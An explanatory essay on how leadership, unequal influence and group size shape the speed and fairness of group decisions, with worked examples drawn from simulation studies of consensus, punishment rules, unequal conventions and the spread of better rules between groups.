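*From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy* (Perret, Hart and Powers, 2020) simulates groups of up to 1,000 people in which one person at a time speaks to 30 listeners. A single number, influence, represents all three traits and is 0.75 for leaders and 0.25 for followers. Each listener's opinion moves toward the speaker's by a share of the gap between them. That share is the speaker's influence minus the listener's, with a minimum of 1%. The table gives the approximate number of discussions a group needs to reach agreement under these rules.

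| Group size | No leader | One leader |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 590 | 40 |
| 500 | 2,950 | 550 |
| 1,000 | 5,900 | 1,800 |

Each additional member adds about six discussions to the time a group of equals needs to reach consensus, and about two on average in a group with one leader. Among equals, each speech moves a listener's opinion only 1% of the way toward the speaker's, so every member must hear nearly 180 speeches. A leader moves each follower halfway, so hearing the leader four or five times is enough. Simulations confirmed that the time to consensus rises more slowly with group size when there is one leader, and that having ten leaders reduces this benefit and makes the time much less predictable.

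The leader's relative advantage shrinks as the group grows, from about fifteen times as fast in a group of 100 to about three times as fast in a group of 1,000. The model doesn't reserve speaking time for the leader, so the leader's share of the talking falls from 45% to 7.5% as more followers compete to speak. An informal leader of a very large group might therefore need a formal right to be heard.

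Groups also reach consensus sooner when each speaker addresses more people at once. Perret and colleagues varied the audience from 10 to 50 people and found that the time to consensus rose most steeply with group size when audiences were small, especially in groups without a leader. By the same calculation as in the table, a group of equals who speak to 10 people at a time needs three times as many discussions as one whose members speak to 30. Building a meeting house may therefore save a village some of the time that having a headman would.

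Estimates of how large a group can be before it needs such an arrangement are rough. According to *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, the archaeologist Gregory Johnson put the limit at around six decision-making units, such as households. *The Standard Model, the Maximalists and the Minimalists*, a study of the huge prehistoric Trypillia settlements of eastern Europe, gives Johnson's figure as seven. With that limit, 500 houses occupied at once would have needed four levels of decision-making, with committees for neighbourhoods and quarters and one leader at the top. The study calls this utterly improbable, partly because archaeologists have found no physical trace of such a hierarchy, and instead assumes a much smaller population organised by neighbourhood.

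### Rules, group size and hierarchy

In these simulations, what the group decides has little or no effect on how well it does. Powers and colleagues connect the decision to the group's success by letting people discuss a rule that determines whether cooperating benefits them. Like Currie and colleagues, they separate a political game, here the discussion, from the economic game it regulates.

The simulated people live on 50 patches, each initially able to support 20 people. Some are asocial and take no part in rules or joint work. The others discuss a rule and then either cooperate or free-ride. Each person also has a preference about the rule and a level of influence. Children inherit all these traits from their parents, with occasional changes, and one in ten moves to another patch.

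The rule, p, is the share of the group's common product that goes to monitoring and punishing free-riders. A cooperator pays 0.1 to add 0.9 to the common product. If nc people cooperate and nd free-ride, their growth rates, which determine how many children they have, are

cooperator: 2 − ι − 0.1

free-rider: 2 − ι − 0.9 p nc / nd

where ι is the cost of the time spent in discussion. With equal numbers of each, cooperating pays better if the group spends more than 11% of its product on punishment. When cooperators outnumber free-riders by nine to one, slightly more than 1% is enough, because the punishment falls on fewer people. When free-riders outnumber cooperators by nine to one, spending the whole product would only make the two equally well off.

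The group invests the rest in something like irrigation, which raises the number of people the patch can support to

20 + 300 × [1 − exp(−0.0075 × 0.9 (1 − p) nc)]

Twenty cooperators who spend 15% on punishment raise the number of individuals their patch can support from 20 to 52. If the group grows to 52 cooperators under the same rule, the patch can support 97. Spending too much on punishment reduces this growth, but a group needs to spend enough to keep its cooperators.

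As a group grows, it needs more discussions to reach its next consensus. Speakers again address 30 listeners at a time, and discussions continue until the standard deviation of opinions is below 0.03. Each discussion lowers the growth rate of everyone who takes part in making the rule by 0.01. In a group of 28 equals, halving the spread of opinions takes about 70 discussions and lowers each member's growth rate by 0.7. In a group of 147, it takes about 340 discussions and lowers the rate by 3.4, more than the whole basic growth rate of 2.

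Groups in which a few people have much more influence than the rest spend less time reaching consensus and have more children, so they send out more migrants. These migrants, mostly followers with a few leaders, spread the same unequal pattern of influence to other patches. When discussion takes less time, a group can keep its rule as it grows, and further growth increases the advantage of having leaders. The process levels off because each extra investment in the land adds less than the one before.

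To test whether hierarchy was necessary, Powers and colleagues ran the simulation with everyone's influence fixed at 0.5. On average over ten runs of 50,000 generations, 14% of people cooperated, compared with 91% when influence could evolve. The average patch could support 28 people instead of 147.

Some societies change in the way this account predicts. Powers and colleagues mention the Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, among whom leaders emerged when people gathered to feed on whales, and bands on the North American Plains that elected a temporary chief for the summer buffalo hunt. These seasonal cases are more informative than comparisons between large and small societies, which differ in many other ways. But the leaders also kept order and the chiefs policed the hunt, so speeding up decisions may not have been their main purpose.

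*Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* (2022) offers a rival explanation, in which larger groups have more aggressive members and more internal conflict, and this conflict leads to hierarchy. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) reviews challenges to the starting assumption that early human groups were mostly egalitarian, including evidence of slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast.

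### Quick decisions and slow improvement

In the simulation by Powers and colleagues, faster decisions within each group helped, up to a point, the whole population arrive at better rules in fewer generations, because large groups of equals did not have time for the discussion that a cooperative rule required.

When Powers and colleagues required opinions to be much closer before a discussion could end, discussions lasted longer and leaders had more chances to speak, so the group's rule ended up nearer to what the leaders wanted. Followers' own preferences then had hardly any effect on the rule, so followers with good preferences no longer had more children than those with bad ones, and followers' preferences drifted at random. Since most migrants were followers, migrants from successful groups no longer carried the preferences behind that success, and they had little influence on the groups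 they joined. Groups settled on rules that set aside too little for punishment, and cooperation failed.

Suppose everyone in a group of 100 wants to spend 5% on punishment, and in each generation newcomers who favour 20% replace ten members. If the group talks until it agrees on the average preference, the rule rises to 6.5% in the first generation and passes 11% in the fifth, which is enough to make cooperation advantageous when half the members cooperate. If one leader instead decides in an evening and passes the position to a child with the same view, the group saves time in every generation, but the rule stays too low, at 5%.

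The strict setting that Powers and colleagues used also made discussion time-consuming in small groups, so rules first appeared later. Their comparison with groups of equals used the easier setting. The simulation therefore shows how leadership can slow the spread of better rules, but equals under the same strict requirement might have done no better.

Leadership can also speed up improvement. When few herders preferred rotation, the camps of five adopted it far more often under a randomly chosen decider than under majority rule. Powers and colleagues suggest that a formally appointed leader could learn rules directly from the leaders of successful groups, so a good rule could spread without followers having to migrate first.

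Once a majority prefers a better rule, a group is less likely to adopt it if one person decides than if members vote. If 60% of a large population prefer the rule, a randomly formed group of 101 adopts it 98% of the time by majority vote, but only 60% of the time if a random member decides. Perret suggests a parallel with genetics, where chance plays a larger part relative to selection when a few individuals have most of the offspring. Very unequal influence might likewise make a group's adoption of a better idea depend more on luck, which Perret raises as a possibility to examine in future models.

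### Whether a vote would save the same time

In the models, everyone wants agreement above all, and the only harm from disagreement is lost time. Real groups can also break up. *Organizational complexity and demographic scale in primary states* (2018) treats splitting and building a hierarchy as the two ways a village can relieve critical scalar stress. Splitting has economic and social disadvantages, but villagers with empty land nearby may well prefer it to having a headman.

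Perret and Powers gave leaders no better information than anyone else, so that any benefit would have to come from influence alone. This isolates the source of the saved time but leaves out the quality of the decision. A leader who knows the pasture well would add to the benefit, but one who rarely visits it would spread a poor judgement just as quickly, while the herders who know better would hardly get to speak. Gavrilets and colleagues note that diverse groups tend to decide more slowly but more accurately, so the group may need some of the time a leader saves.

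None of these studies compares leadership with voting. Perret and colleagues deliberately consider societies without voting systems, and Powers and colleagues used discussion among equals as their control. Their own results suggest that large groups in these models need a way to decide that reduces members' payoffs only slightly, and that having a leader is just one such way. In an earlier version of their model, a group took the average of its members' preferences, and taking part reduced each member's payoff by a fixed amount, regardless of group size. Groups grew from about 20 people to several hundred without leaders and spent 15–20% of their product on punishment. In the 2023 version, cooperative rules also evolved without hierarchy when discussion did not reduce payoffs.

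Voting may be faster than talking until everyone agrees. A hundred people can cast a hundred ballots in far less time than they can hold 2,000 conversations, though they may first spend weeks arguing about what to put on the ballot. Theory offers little guidance on the total time. *A note on the consensus time of mean-field majority-rule dynamics* (2009) models people who meet repeatedly in random groups, where everyone present adopts the majority opinion. As long as the average meeting has a finite size, the time to complete agreement grows with the logarithm of the population, so each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount of time. But the model assumes that people in the minority change their opinion at every meeting, which voters who lose a ballot need not do.

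That difference matters when a rule depends on voluntary compliance. In the pasture game, a vote of eleven to nine is quick but leaves too few willing households to sustain rotation without enforcement. A discussion that persuades all twenty households takes longer, but if they do what they agreed to, the rule holds from the first season. When the village can easily enforce a majority decision, it has less reason to spend time on a longer discussion.

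Delegation saves the most time when there are many rules to make. Powers and colleagues cite the Kapauku of Papua, who had around 120 rules, and the United States, where 40,000 new laws took effect in 2014. At 2,000 discussions per rule, a group of 100 equals would need 240,000 to settle 120 rules. Choosing one person to decide them all might take no longer than settling a single rule, although that person may then choose rules for personal benefit. Gavrilets and colleagues found that having a highly respected member does not by itself bring quick agreement, because the others still have to be persuaded, whereas a formal leader can act before they agree.

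## Unequal influence: leaders and elites

A headman who decides alone saves the village long discussions, but he may decide in his own favour. The harm depends on how far his interests differ from the other villagers' and how much more his wishes count than theirs.

### Weighing members' payoffs

Most groups fall somewhere between one person deciding everything and all members counting equally. A weighted sum can describe the whole range. The group adopts the rule r that gives the largest value of

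w1π1(r) + w2π2(r) + … + wnπn(r)

where πi(r) is member i's payoff under the rule and wi is the weight of that payoff in the decision. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, represent a society's political institutions in this way, with weights that stand for the relative power of different groups. Nobody has to do the sum. It is a compact description of where bargaining, custom and pressure end up.

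With equal weights, the group always picks the efficient rule, which a majority vote doesn't guarantee.

Suppose a leader and nine followers choose between two rules. Under equal sharing, each person gets 10. Under tribute, the leader gets 30 and each follower gets 6, so the total falls from 100 to 84. Each follower has a weight of 1.

| Leader's weight | Weighted sum, equal sharing | Weighted sum, tribute |
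|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 105 | 99 |
| 1.8 | 108 | 108 |
| 3 | 120 | 144 |

The group switches to the inefficient rule once the leader has more than 1.8 times a follower's influence. At that threshold, the leader holds a sixth of the group's total influence, far less than a dictator would. The threshold is the followers' total loss divided by the leader's gain, here 36/20. If tribute left the followers with only 2 each, the leader would need 3.6 times a follower's influence. As a leader gains influence, the group therefore adopts mildly wasteful rules before ruinous ones.

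### A leader with a share of the output

Now suppose custom entitles the leader to a quarter of whatever the group produces under either rule. The leader gets 25 from the efficient rule and 21 from the other, and the followers also do better under the efficient rule. The group then chooses the efficient rule regardless of how much influence the leader has.

A small share of output gives the leader less reason to reject an inefficient rule that brings private gains. If the inefficient rule also brings gifts worth 3 from a neighbouring chief, a leader with a quarter of the output turns them down, because choosing that rule would mean losing 4. A leader with a tenth would lose only 1.6 and accepts them. The followers end up with 75 in the first case and 75.6 in the second, so the leader's larger share leaves them barely worse off.

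All this depends on the leader being unable to change the share. Suppose nine followers could harvest 90 in total, but plant less when they expect to lose more, so that the harvest falls by the same percentage as the leader takes in tribute. A leader free to set the tribute would get the most income by taking 50%, which yields 22.5 from a harvest of 45.

Followers can limit this somewhat by leaving. Gavrilets and Currie describe a model by Hooper, Kaplan and Boone in which people choose between groups without leaders and groups whose leaders punish free-riders in return for a tax. Paid leadership can evolve if enforcement is too costly for members to do themselves but the gains from cooperation still cover its cost.

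### Foresight or imitation

A leader who would benefit from a cooperative rule may still not enforce it, because the effort comes before the benefit. *Foresight in a Game of Leadership* (Perry and Gavrilets, 2020) studies this problem with one leader and one subordinate.

Suppose the subordinate gives up 7 to produce something worth 10 and hands 4 of it to the leader, for a net loss of 1. The leader loses 1 by inspecting. If the leader catches the subordinate shirking, the leader loses another 1 by punishing, and the subordinate loses 3. A subordinate who expects an inspection will produce, because losing 1 is better than losing 3. But in any single round, the leader does better by not inspecting, getting 4 instead of 3 if the subordinate produces and 0 instead of −2 if the subordinate shirks. So the leader never inspects and the subordinate never produces, although together they would gain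 2 if the rule were enforced.

Perry and Gavrilets show that a leader needs foresight, which means seeing that inspecting now will change what the subordinate does next. Thinking about what the subordinate is thinking isn't enough, because a leader who does this correctly still finds that inspection isn't worthwhile in the current round. They measure foresight by the weight ω that the leader puts on the next round's payoff, with 1 − ω on the current round's.

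In the example, a leader starts inspecting a shirker if 4ω > 2(1 − ω), that is, if ω is above one third. Once the subordinate is producing, the leader loses only 1 by inspecting and continues if ω is above one fifth. A leader whose ω is between these values would maintain existing enforcement but wouldn't introduce it, so two groups with identical leaders can live under different rules because of their history. A larger share for the leader lowers both thresholds.

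Leaders without foresight may also learn to inspect by copying other leaders. A leader who inspects, for whatever reason, earns 3 a round once the subordinate starts producing, while leaders who don't inspect earn nothing. Others who notice the difference can copy the practice without understanding why it works. Perry and Gavrilets compared several models of how people choose, including reinforcement learning and best replies with errors, and found that only foresight and this kind of copying were effective in promoting both inspection and production.

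Gavrilets and Shrestha (2021), in *Evolving institutions for collective action by selective imitation and self-interested design*, extend the comparison to groups in which several members produce a shared good and a leader punishes free-riders. The group contends with nature in some versions of the model and with rival groups in others. Under selective imitation, leaders copy more successful leaders, while under self-interested design they work out what would benefit themselves. Both processes can establish effective punishment and raise production. Foresight makes leaders more willing to punish, but selective imitation does better if leaders care little about the future. The two processes together can reach the final state faster than either alone.

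Gavrilets and Currie later stated the result more strongly, describing self-interested design as more powerful than imitation, though equally powerful under some conditions. One likely reason is that imitation requires an earlier success elsewhere, whereas a leader with foresight can act without one.

These leaders raise production because they receive part of it. The same foresight would help a leader design a profitable tribute. Gavrilets and Currie also describe work by Frey and Atkisson on two-person games in which whoever earns more is allowed to change the rules. About half the cases end in a game where both players get their favourite outcome, but that proportion falls quickly as the number of players rises, so self-interested rule changes seem to work better for pairs than for larger groups.

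### Rules made by those who can enforce them

In *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) argue that much of the variety in human rules comes from such self-interest. According to their self-interested enforcement hypothesis, a rule's content depends on how well each party can enforce what it wants and how far the parties' interests overlap. The ability to enforce corresponds to the weights in the weighted sum, and the overlap of interests corresponds to the payoffs.

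Among the Kachin of highland Burma, whom the anthropologist Edmund Leach studied, rules differed along with the weights. In some networks of villages, lineages regarded each other as equals. Villagers there owed their headmen no tribute, and the compensation for an offence was the same whoever the victim was. In other networks, a chief ruled over ranked lineages. Villagers unrelated to him had to give him part of a hind leg from every four-footed animal they killed, and offences against high-ranking people required more compensation. Singh and colleagues find a similar contrast between merchant ships and pirate ships. The law allowed merchant captains to use force on their crews, and the rules on board favoured the captains. Pirates owned their ships jointly, and no law backed any one of them. Their rules were more democratic, and they shared what they took.

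Overlapping interests matter even when power is very unequal. The Inca state made its subjects work for it in turns, a system called the mit'a. Some of this labour supported priests and filled the king's stores, but some went into towns and a postal service. The Spanish kept the system and demanded a seventh of the adult men for the silver and mercury mines. Both rulers could compel people to work, but the Spanish had less to gain from their subjects' long-term prosperity.

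People with similar power can also design rules together. Fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, spent ten years developing a system that assigned fishing spots at random and rotated them regularly, which reduced overfishing and quarrels. Powerful people also sometimes make rules that suit nearly everyone. After a dispute over a horse taken without permission, Cheyenne chiefs banned borrowing horses without asking and announced that anyone who tried to keep one would be whipped.

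Singh and colleagues were responding to researchers who see competition between groups as the main source of cooperative rules. Those researchers argue that punishment can stabilise almost any rule, useful or not, so it can't explain which rules survive. In their view, better rules survive because the groups that have them outlast the others. According to Singh and colleagues, Richerson and colleagues (2016) doubted that any alternative could easily explain institutionalised cooperation. Chudek and colleagues (2013) thought deliberate design mattered little, partly because people are bad at predicting the results of complicated processes.

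Singh and colleagues reply that the models behind this view usually assume everyone loses the same amount by punishing, and leave out whether the punisher benefits from the rule. Without these simplifications, enforcement itself favours some rules over others. They add that people can often design rules and understand their effects, as the Cheyenne chiefs did. The sceptics also have a good case on this last point. Molho and colleagues, who include Singh, later argued that groups have more trouble producing and filtering new rules than new tools.

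Those who stress competition can also cite a simulation by Turchin and colleagues of the spread of large states across Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. Gavrilets and Currie report that it accounted for 65% of the variation in the historical record, and that without competition between societies, the institutions that hold large states together never became more common. But in the simulation, those institutions appeared and disappeared at random, and were easier to lose than to gain. The simulation didn't include people who might introduce them on purpose, so it can't show that deliberate design was unimportant.

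The two accounts differ most clearly when a rule is good for the group and bad for its rulers. If groups copied successful neighbours, such rules would spread. Singh and colleagues expect rulers to copy whatever benefits them, and they cite the segregation laws that southern American states borrowed from one another after Reconstruction. They also cite Nicholas I of Russia and Franz Joseph of Austria, who are said to have held back factories and railways because workers gathered in cities could organise more easily. Peter the Great tried to copy successful European institutions, but many of his reforms failed because the officials who had to enforce them gained nothing from them.

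Singh and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. The anthropologist Irving Goldman's comparison of 19 Polynesian societies is more systematic. In the most stratified societies, rules moved more food to chiefs and the gentry, and commoners lost their property rights. Even here, cause and effect are hard to separate, since a rule that feeds the chief's followers also makes the chief stronger.

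Self-interest may produce an institution that conquest then spreads. In the Chinese state of Qin, for example, the statesman Shang Yang introduced reforms to weaken the slave-owning aristocracy, to the benefit of a rising class of landlords. The reforms also let the state mobilise far more resources, and Qin went on to conquer its neighbours.

### Why a large class can stay worse off

Unequal rules can also last where no elite organises to defend them. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2024) extends models in which a convention changes when enough people happen to depart from it at once. In the extended model, the classes can differ in size, and departures are partly deliberate, so people mostly break a convention in favour of one that would suit their own class, for example by going on strike or refusing to give up a seat on a segregated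 bus.

Suppose landlords and tenants can use either of two customary contracts. The equal contract pays each side 5, while the unequal one pays the landlord 7 and the tenant 2, for a total of 9 instead of 10. If the two sides insist on different contracts, neither gets anything. These payoffs are invented, but the equations come from an earlier draft, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017).

If departures are entirely deliberate, only tenants challenge the unequal contract and only landlords challenge the equal one. Landlords give up the unequal contract when more than seven twelfths of the tenants refuse it, because a landlord then expects more from getting 5 from those tenants than from getting 7 from the rest. Tenants give up the equal contract when more than five sevenths of the landlords refuse it, so the landlords need a larger fraction of their class to refuse. If there are ten landlords,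 at least eight must refuse, regardless of the number of tenants.

The table assumes that each person who would gain from a change has a 10% chance of departing in any season.

| Number of tenants | Tenants who must refuse in the same season | Seasons until the unequal contract ends | Seasons until the equal contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6,800 | 2.7 million |
| 20 | 12 | 17 million | 2.7 million |
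| 100 | 59 | 3 × 10³² | 2.7 million |

With ten tenants, the equal contract lasts far longer than the unequal one, but with twenty the unequal contract lasts far longer, and with a hundred it is practically permanent. The payoffs are the same in every row, but as a class grows, its members become much less likely to act mostly at the same moment by chance. Similarly, ten coin tosses come up at least 60% heads far more often than a thousand do. Hwang and colleagues point out that the effect doesn't come from members of large groups leaving the effort to others, or from plentiful labour being cheap.

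If departures were accidental, group size would have the opposite effect. Three landlords offering equal terms by mistake would be enough to end the unequal contract. A large number of tenants would protect the equal contract, because 42 out of 100 would have to accept less by mistake to end it. Inequality would then end because the rich were careless, which Hwang and colleagues consider a poor description of history.

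Real behaviour probably lies in between. In Hwang and colleagues' model, people depart in favour of their own class with probability ε and against it with probability ε^ι, so a higher ι means more deliberate behaviour. When there are enough tenants, the unequal contract is more durable in the long run if ι exceeds the tenant's pay under the equal contract divided by the pay under the unequal one, which is 5/2 in this example. Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Neary in which participants departed from their best reply 20.85% of the time when they liked it less than the alternative, and 2.25% of the time when they liked it more. Those rates correspond to an ι of about 2.4, just below the 2.5 threshold. If the unequal contract paid tenants 3, however, an ι of 1.7 would be enough. Moderately unfair conventions may therefore be harder to displace than very harsh ones.

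Unequal information can have the same effect as unequal numbers. Suppose a tenant knows only two landlords, while a landlord hears about ten tenants, and each person has a 10% chance of refusing in a given season. The tenant gives in if both landlords refuse, which happens about once in 100 seasons. The landlord gives in only if at least six tenants refuse, about once in 6,800 seasons. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why unequal norms persist between men and women, even though the two groups are about the same size. Men who move about in public see how a large number of women behave, while women confined to their households see only a few men.

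One such convention is addressing inferiors with a familiar pronoun and superiors with a formal one, as with *tu* and *vous* in French. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2017) note in *The Evolution of Egalitarian Sociolinguistic Conventions* that this was the norm in many Indo-European languages for at least 500 years, although egalitarian speakers repeatedly challenged it.

The size of their class is a disadvantage to the tenants only because each acts alone. If they formed an association whose majority decisions bound all members, a single vote could replace 59 simultaneous refusals. The landlords could organise too, and ten people can do so more easily than a hundred. Bowles, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *How institutions and cultures change*, therefore separate changes that elites planned from those that many people brought about without coordinating, and place the end of serfdom in the second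 group.

### When the powerful give power away

Bisin and Verdier are more hopeful that inefficient rules can change, because in their model those who hold power can benefit from sharing it. The weights in the group's decision change over time, and power tends to pass to whichever subgroup is better able to take account of the harm a policy does to others.

The harvest example shows why a ruler might agree to this. Once the crop is in, a very powerful leader will be tempted to take most of it, say 80%. The followers expect this and plant so little that the harvest is 18, of which the leader gets 14.4 and they get 3.6. Promising to take less doesn't help, because nobody believes it. But if the leader gave the followers enough say to hold the tribute at 50%, the harvest would be 45 and each side would get 22.5, so both would gain. Bisin and Verdier see a parallel in England after the revolution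 of 1688. On a well-known account, new institutions there made it possible to trust the crown's promises about taxes.

In their model, values change along with power. In one hypothetical society, the elite consists of aristocrats, who prize leisure and live off taxes, and bourgeois, who share the workers' preferences. If the bourgeois are strong enough, they give the workers some control over taxation. Taxes fall, workers produce more, and aristocrats have less reason to pass on their way of life, which makes further reform easier. If the aristocrats are too strong at the start, these reforms don't begin.

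Reform doesn't always reinforce itself in this way. In another of their societies, civic-minded citizens improve the work of a corrupt bureaucracy. The more such citizens there are, the less citizens need formal power. A reform that widens representation can then reduce civic-mindedness and so lose part of its effect.

The process can also stop at an inefficient point. Bisin and Verdier mostly assume that each change in power is made with only its immediate effects in mind, but they discuss a "slippery slope" as an extension. Suppose our leader expects that followers who can hold the tribute at 50% will soon push it down to 10%. The harvest would then reach 81, but the leader would receive only 8.1, less than the original 14.4, and might well refuse the first step. The foresight that leads rulers to punish free-riders could in this case keep them from sharing power. Bisin and Verdier cite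 the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who attributes most of the transitions to democracy he studied to rulers who failed to anticipate where their reforms would lead.

None of the landlords or tenants can change the contract for everybody, whereas Bisin and Verdier assume a government that sets policy and a procedure for changing who influences it.

### Leaders, followers and fights between groups

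Unequal influence also affects how a group treats its neighbours. According to the democratic peace hypothesis, autocracies fight more wars than democracies because their leaders can fight for private gain. Hunt, Patel and colleagues (2024) ask in *The evolution of democratic peace in animal societies* whether the hypothesis could also hold for animals.

In their model, two groups meet over a resource worth V, and each group acts either as a Hawk or as a Dove. Two Doves share the resource, and a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove. Two Hawks fight, and the loser bears a cost C that is larger than V. Chance makes a fraction f of each group leaders and the rest followers. Every animal has an evolved tendency to favour Hawk when it leads, PL, and another when it follows, PF. The group acts as a Hawk with probability

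P = [f·PL + Ω(1 − f)·PF] / [f + Ω(1 − f)]

where Ω is a follower's influence compared with a leader's, from 0 (none) to 1 (equal). This is again a weighted sum, though of members' choices instead of their payoffs.

In the main example, 30% of the animals are leaders, and the harm from losing a fight is twice the value of the resource, V. A leader gets about 22% more of the resource than a follower and bears about 18% less of the harm. Groups evolve to act as Hawks 66% of the time if leaders alone decide and 44% of the time if followers control the decision. Fights break out when both groups act as Hawks, so follower control reduces them from 44% of meetings to 20%. The two groups' combined payoff per meeting rises from 0.12V to 0.61V, because the resource always goes to somebody and only fighting destroys value.

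However, giving followers slightly more influence does not make the group less aggressive, because leaders evolve to compensate. When a follower counts for a tenth as much as a leader (Ω = 0.1), followers always favour Dove, but leaders favour Hawk 82% of the time instead of 66%. Once Ω reaches 0.22, leaders favour Hawk every time and cannot compensate any further. Aggression then falls as followers gain influence, until it reaches the level followers prefer at Ω = 0.54.

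Whether sharing decisions makes groups more peaceful depends on who profits from conflict. If leading is dangerous and followers enjoy the spoils, sharing the decision makes groups more aggressive, which Hunt and colleagues call democratic war. Banded mongooses are an example of the opposite case, in which leaders profit. Females often lead their groups into conflict, are less likely than other members to die in it, and gain mating opportunities from it. Fights between groups are frequent and violent. This is consistent with the model, but one species with unequal leadership can't show that sharing decisions would have made it more peaceful.

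Hunt and colleagues assume that every group divides influence in the same way. If followers took control of a single group while leaders still ran its neighbours, then under the same payoffs that group would always back down, because fighting such aggressive opponents would cost its followers more than they could expect to win. The group would often lose the resource, but its average payoff would still be nearly three times that of its neighbours.

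## How better rules spread between groups

Once one village in the valley rotates its pasture successfully, the practice can spread to the others through conquest, imitation or migration. Researchers count all three processes as cultural group selection, but the processes work at very different speeds, and how a village makes decisions affects each differently.

### Replacing defeated groups

Some of the best figures on how often groups disappear come from New Guinea. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* summarises a 1995 study of clan warfare there by Soltis, Boyd and Richerson. Depending on the ethnic group, between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans died out per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%. A clan typically ended when it lost a war and most of its members scattered to other clans where they had relatives. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same study for a lower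 rate, 10% every 25 years.

These rates limit how fast warfare alone can spread a better rule. Suppose that each generation a fraction e of the clans without the rule dies out, no clans with the rule do, and the surviving clans fill the empty land in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the rule to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) each generation. At the median rate, the rule takes about 24 generations, or 600 years, to go from 10% of clans to 90%. At the highest rate it takes about 290 years, and at the lowest about 6,800. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson themselves estimated 500 to 1,000 years. It may take even longer, since clans also lose wars because they are small or unlucky.

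Turchin adds that clans are the wrong groups to count when explaining large societies. Neighbouring clans belong to the same language group, and New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole language groups seldom replace one another. Clan wars can favour a better grazing rule if each clan sets its own, but not if the rule is a custom of the whole language group, because the winning clan then brings the same rule the defeated clan already had.

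The members of a defeated group don't necessarily die, either. They can disband and join the winners, according to *Model 11*, a programming tutorial that recreates a 2003 model by Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson. According to Cooney (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, the simulations behind that model combined fights between groups with members giving up some of their own payoff to punish free-riders, and this combination sustained cooperation in cases where punishment alone could not. In Cooney's own version, where richer groups tend to win, making punishment harsher sometimes lowered the population's average payoff before raising it, so a village that wants the benefit of a fine may have to set it fairly high.

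### Copying a richer neighbour

Copying can spread a rule much faster because no war has to happen first. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) models people who copy members of other groups as well as their own. To illustrate with the pasture game, suppose an open-grazing village with no decision procedure lies next to a village where everybody rotates. Each season goes as follows.

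1. Every household earns its average payoff from dealing with the other households in its own village.
2. It compares this with the earnings of one other household, which lives next door with probability m and in its own village otherwise.
3. If the other household earned more, it adopts that household's practice with a probability of 0.1 times the difference.

An open-grazing household earns 3 and sees rotating households next door earning 5, so it sometimes switches. It then earns very little, because hardly anyone in its own village rotates, and comparisons at home draw it back. If x is the share of the village that rotates, the change in x per season is

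0.1 × (1 − x) × [m(2 − x) − (1 − m)x(3 − 4x)]

The term with 2 − x is the effect of comparisons with the neighbouring village, which moves households towards rotation. The other term moves them back towards open grazing until three quarters of the village rotate. Rotation takes over only if households make more than about 26% of their comparisons with the neighbouring village. At 5%, rotation stalls at about 4% of households. At 30%, it takes about 100 seasons to reach 90% of households.

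A rule spreads far more easily when it pays more. If mutual rotation paid 8 instead of 5, the share of outside comparisons needed for it to spread would fall from 26% to about 6%, and with a 30% share the change would take about 12 seasons. Contact helps because people consider earnings when deciding whether to copy their neighbours. If households copied their neighbours' habits regardless of earnings, contact could just as easily destroy rotation, which breaks down once more than a quarter of a village grazes openly.

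In *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, Collins quotes a passage that describes the published result as a good behaviour spreading from a single group through many others that were stuck with a worse one. Collins asks whether this is really group selection, since a trait that spreads within the new group would seem to need an individual advantage. In the pasture example, rotation has no such advantage at first. Households copy neighbours whose earnings depend on living among other rotators, and the copiers are worse off until enough of them have switched. After that, rotation spreads because it is in each household's own interest.

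With a binding vote, the mistake is no longer needed. Households now copy preferences, and nobody rotates until the village adopts the rule. Until then, everyone in the village earns 3 whatever they prefer, so comparing earnings with neighbours no longer turns supporters against rotation. Each opponent comes to favour rotation with probability 0.2m per season, and the village switches when it has enough supporters. The table gives the approximate average time before the village of twenty switches, assuming that everyone complies with the decision.

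| How the village decides | 30% of comparisons next door | 5% of comparisons next door |
|---|---|---|
| No common decision | 100 seasons | Rotation never takes over |
| One supporter is enough | 1 season | 5 seasons |
| Majority (eleven of twenty) | 13 seasons | 77 seasons |
| Headman alone | 17 seasons | 100 seasons |
| Unanimity | 60 seasons | 360 seasons |

Even when the decision must be unanimous, a village adopts a rule that would never have taken hold at the lower level of contact if households had imitated their neighbours separately. A majority decides slightly faster on average than a headman because a single person can take a very long time to notice the neighbouring village's rule, while the eleventh of twenty households to notice it seldom takes that long. The headman would adopt the rule much sooner on average if he travelled more than other villagers, but he might never adopt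 it if it meant losing his tribute.

Villages can copy only the practices they can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts radios with good bookkeeping. Neighbouring lobster crews can tell that a gang uses radios from the antennas on its boats, but outsiders may never notice a good bookkeeping system. Good bookkeeping could still spread if gangs without it tended to fail. Similarly, villagers can see that a neighbouring village has closed half of a pasture, but they may not see the arrangements that make people respect the closure.

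Boyd and Richerson stress that copying also lets a village combine rules from several places. It might take rotation from one neighbour and a fairer way of setting fines from another. Conquest is more likely to impose all of the victor's rules, good and bad.

*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* reports an objection by the philosopher Kim Sterelny that is also based on this mixing. Selection needs lines of descent along which traits pass reliably, but people learn from many members of their community and from their own experience, so a custom has no clear parent. The objection seems weaker for a rule that a village adopts by a formal decision, because the villagers can copy the next village's dates and fines exactly, even if they learned about rotation from a dozen people.

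### Moving to a better village

Boyd and Richerson modelled in 2009 how better rules spread through migration. People tend to leave groups that do badly for groups that do well, so more people end up living under the better rule even if no group changes its rule. In their model, the outcome depends on how strongly newcomers adapt to local ways compared with how many keep arriving.

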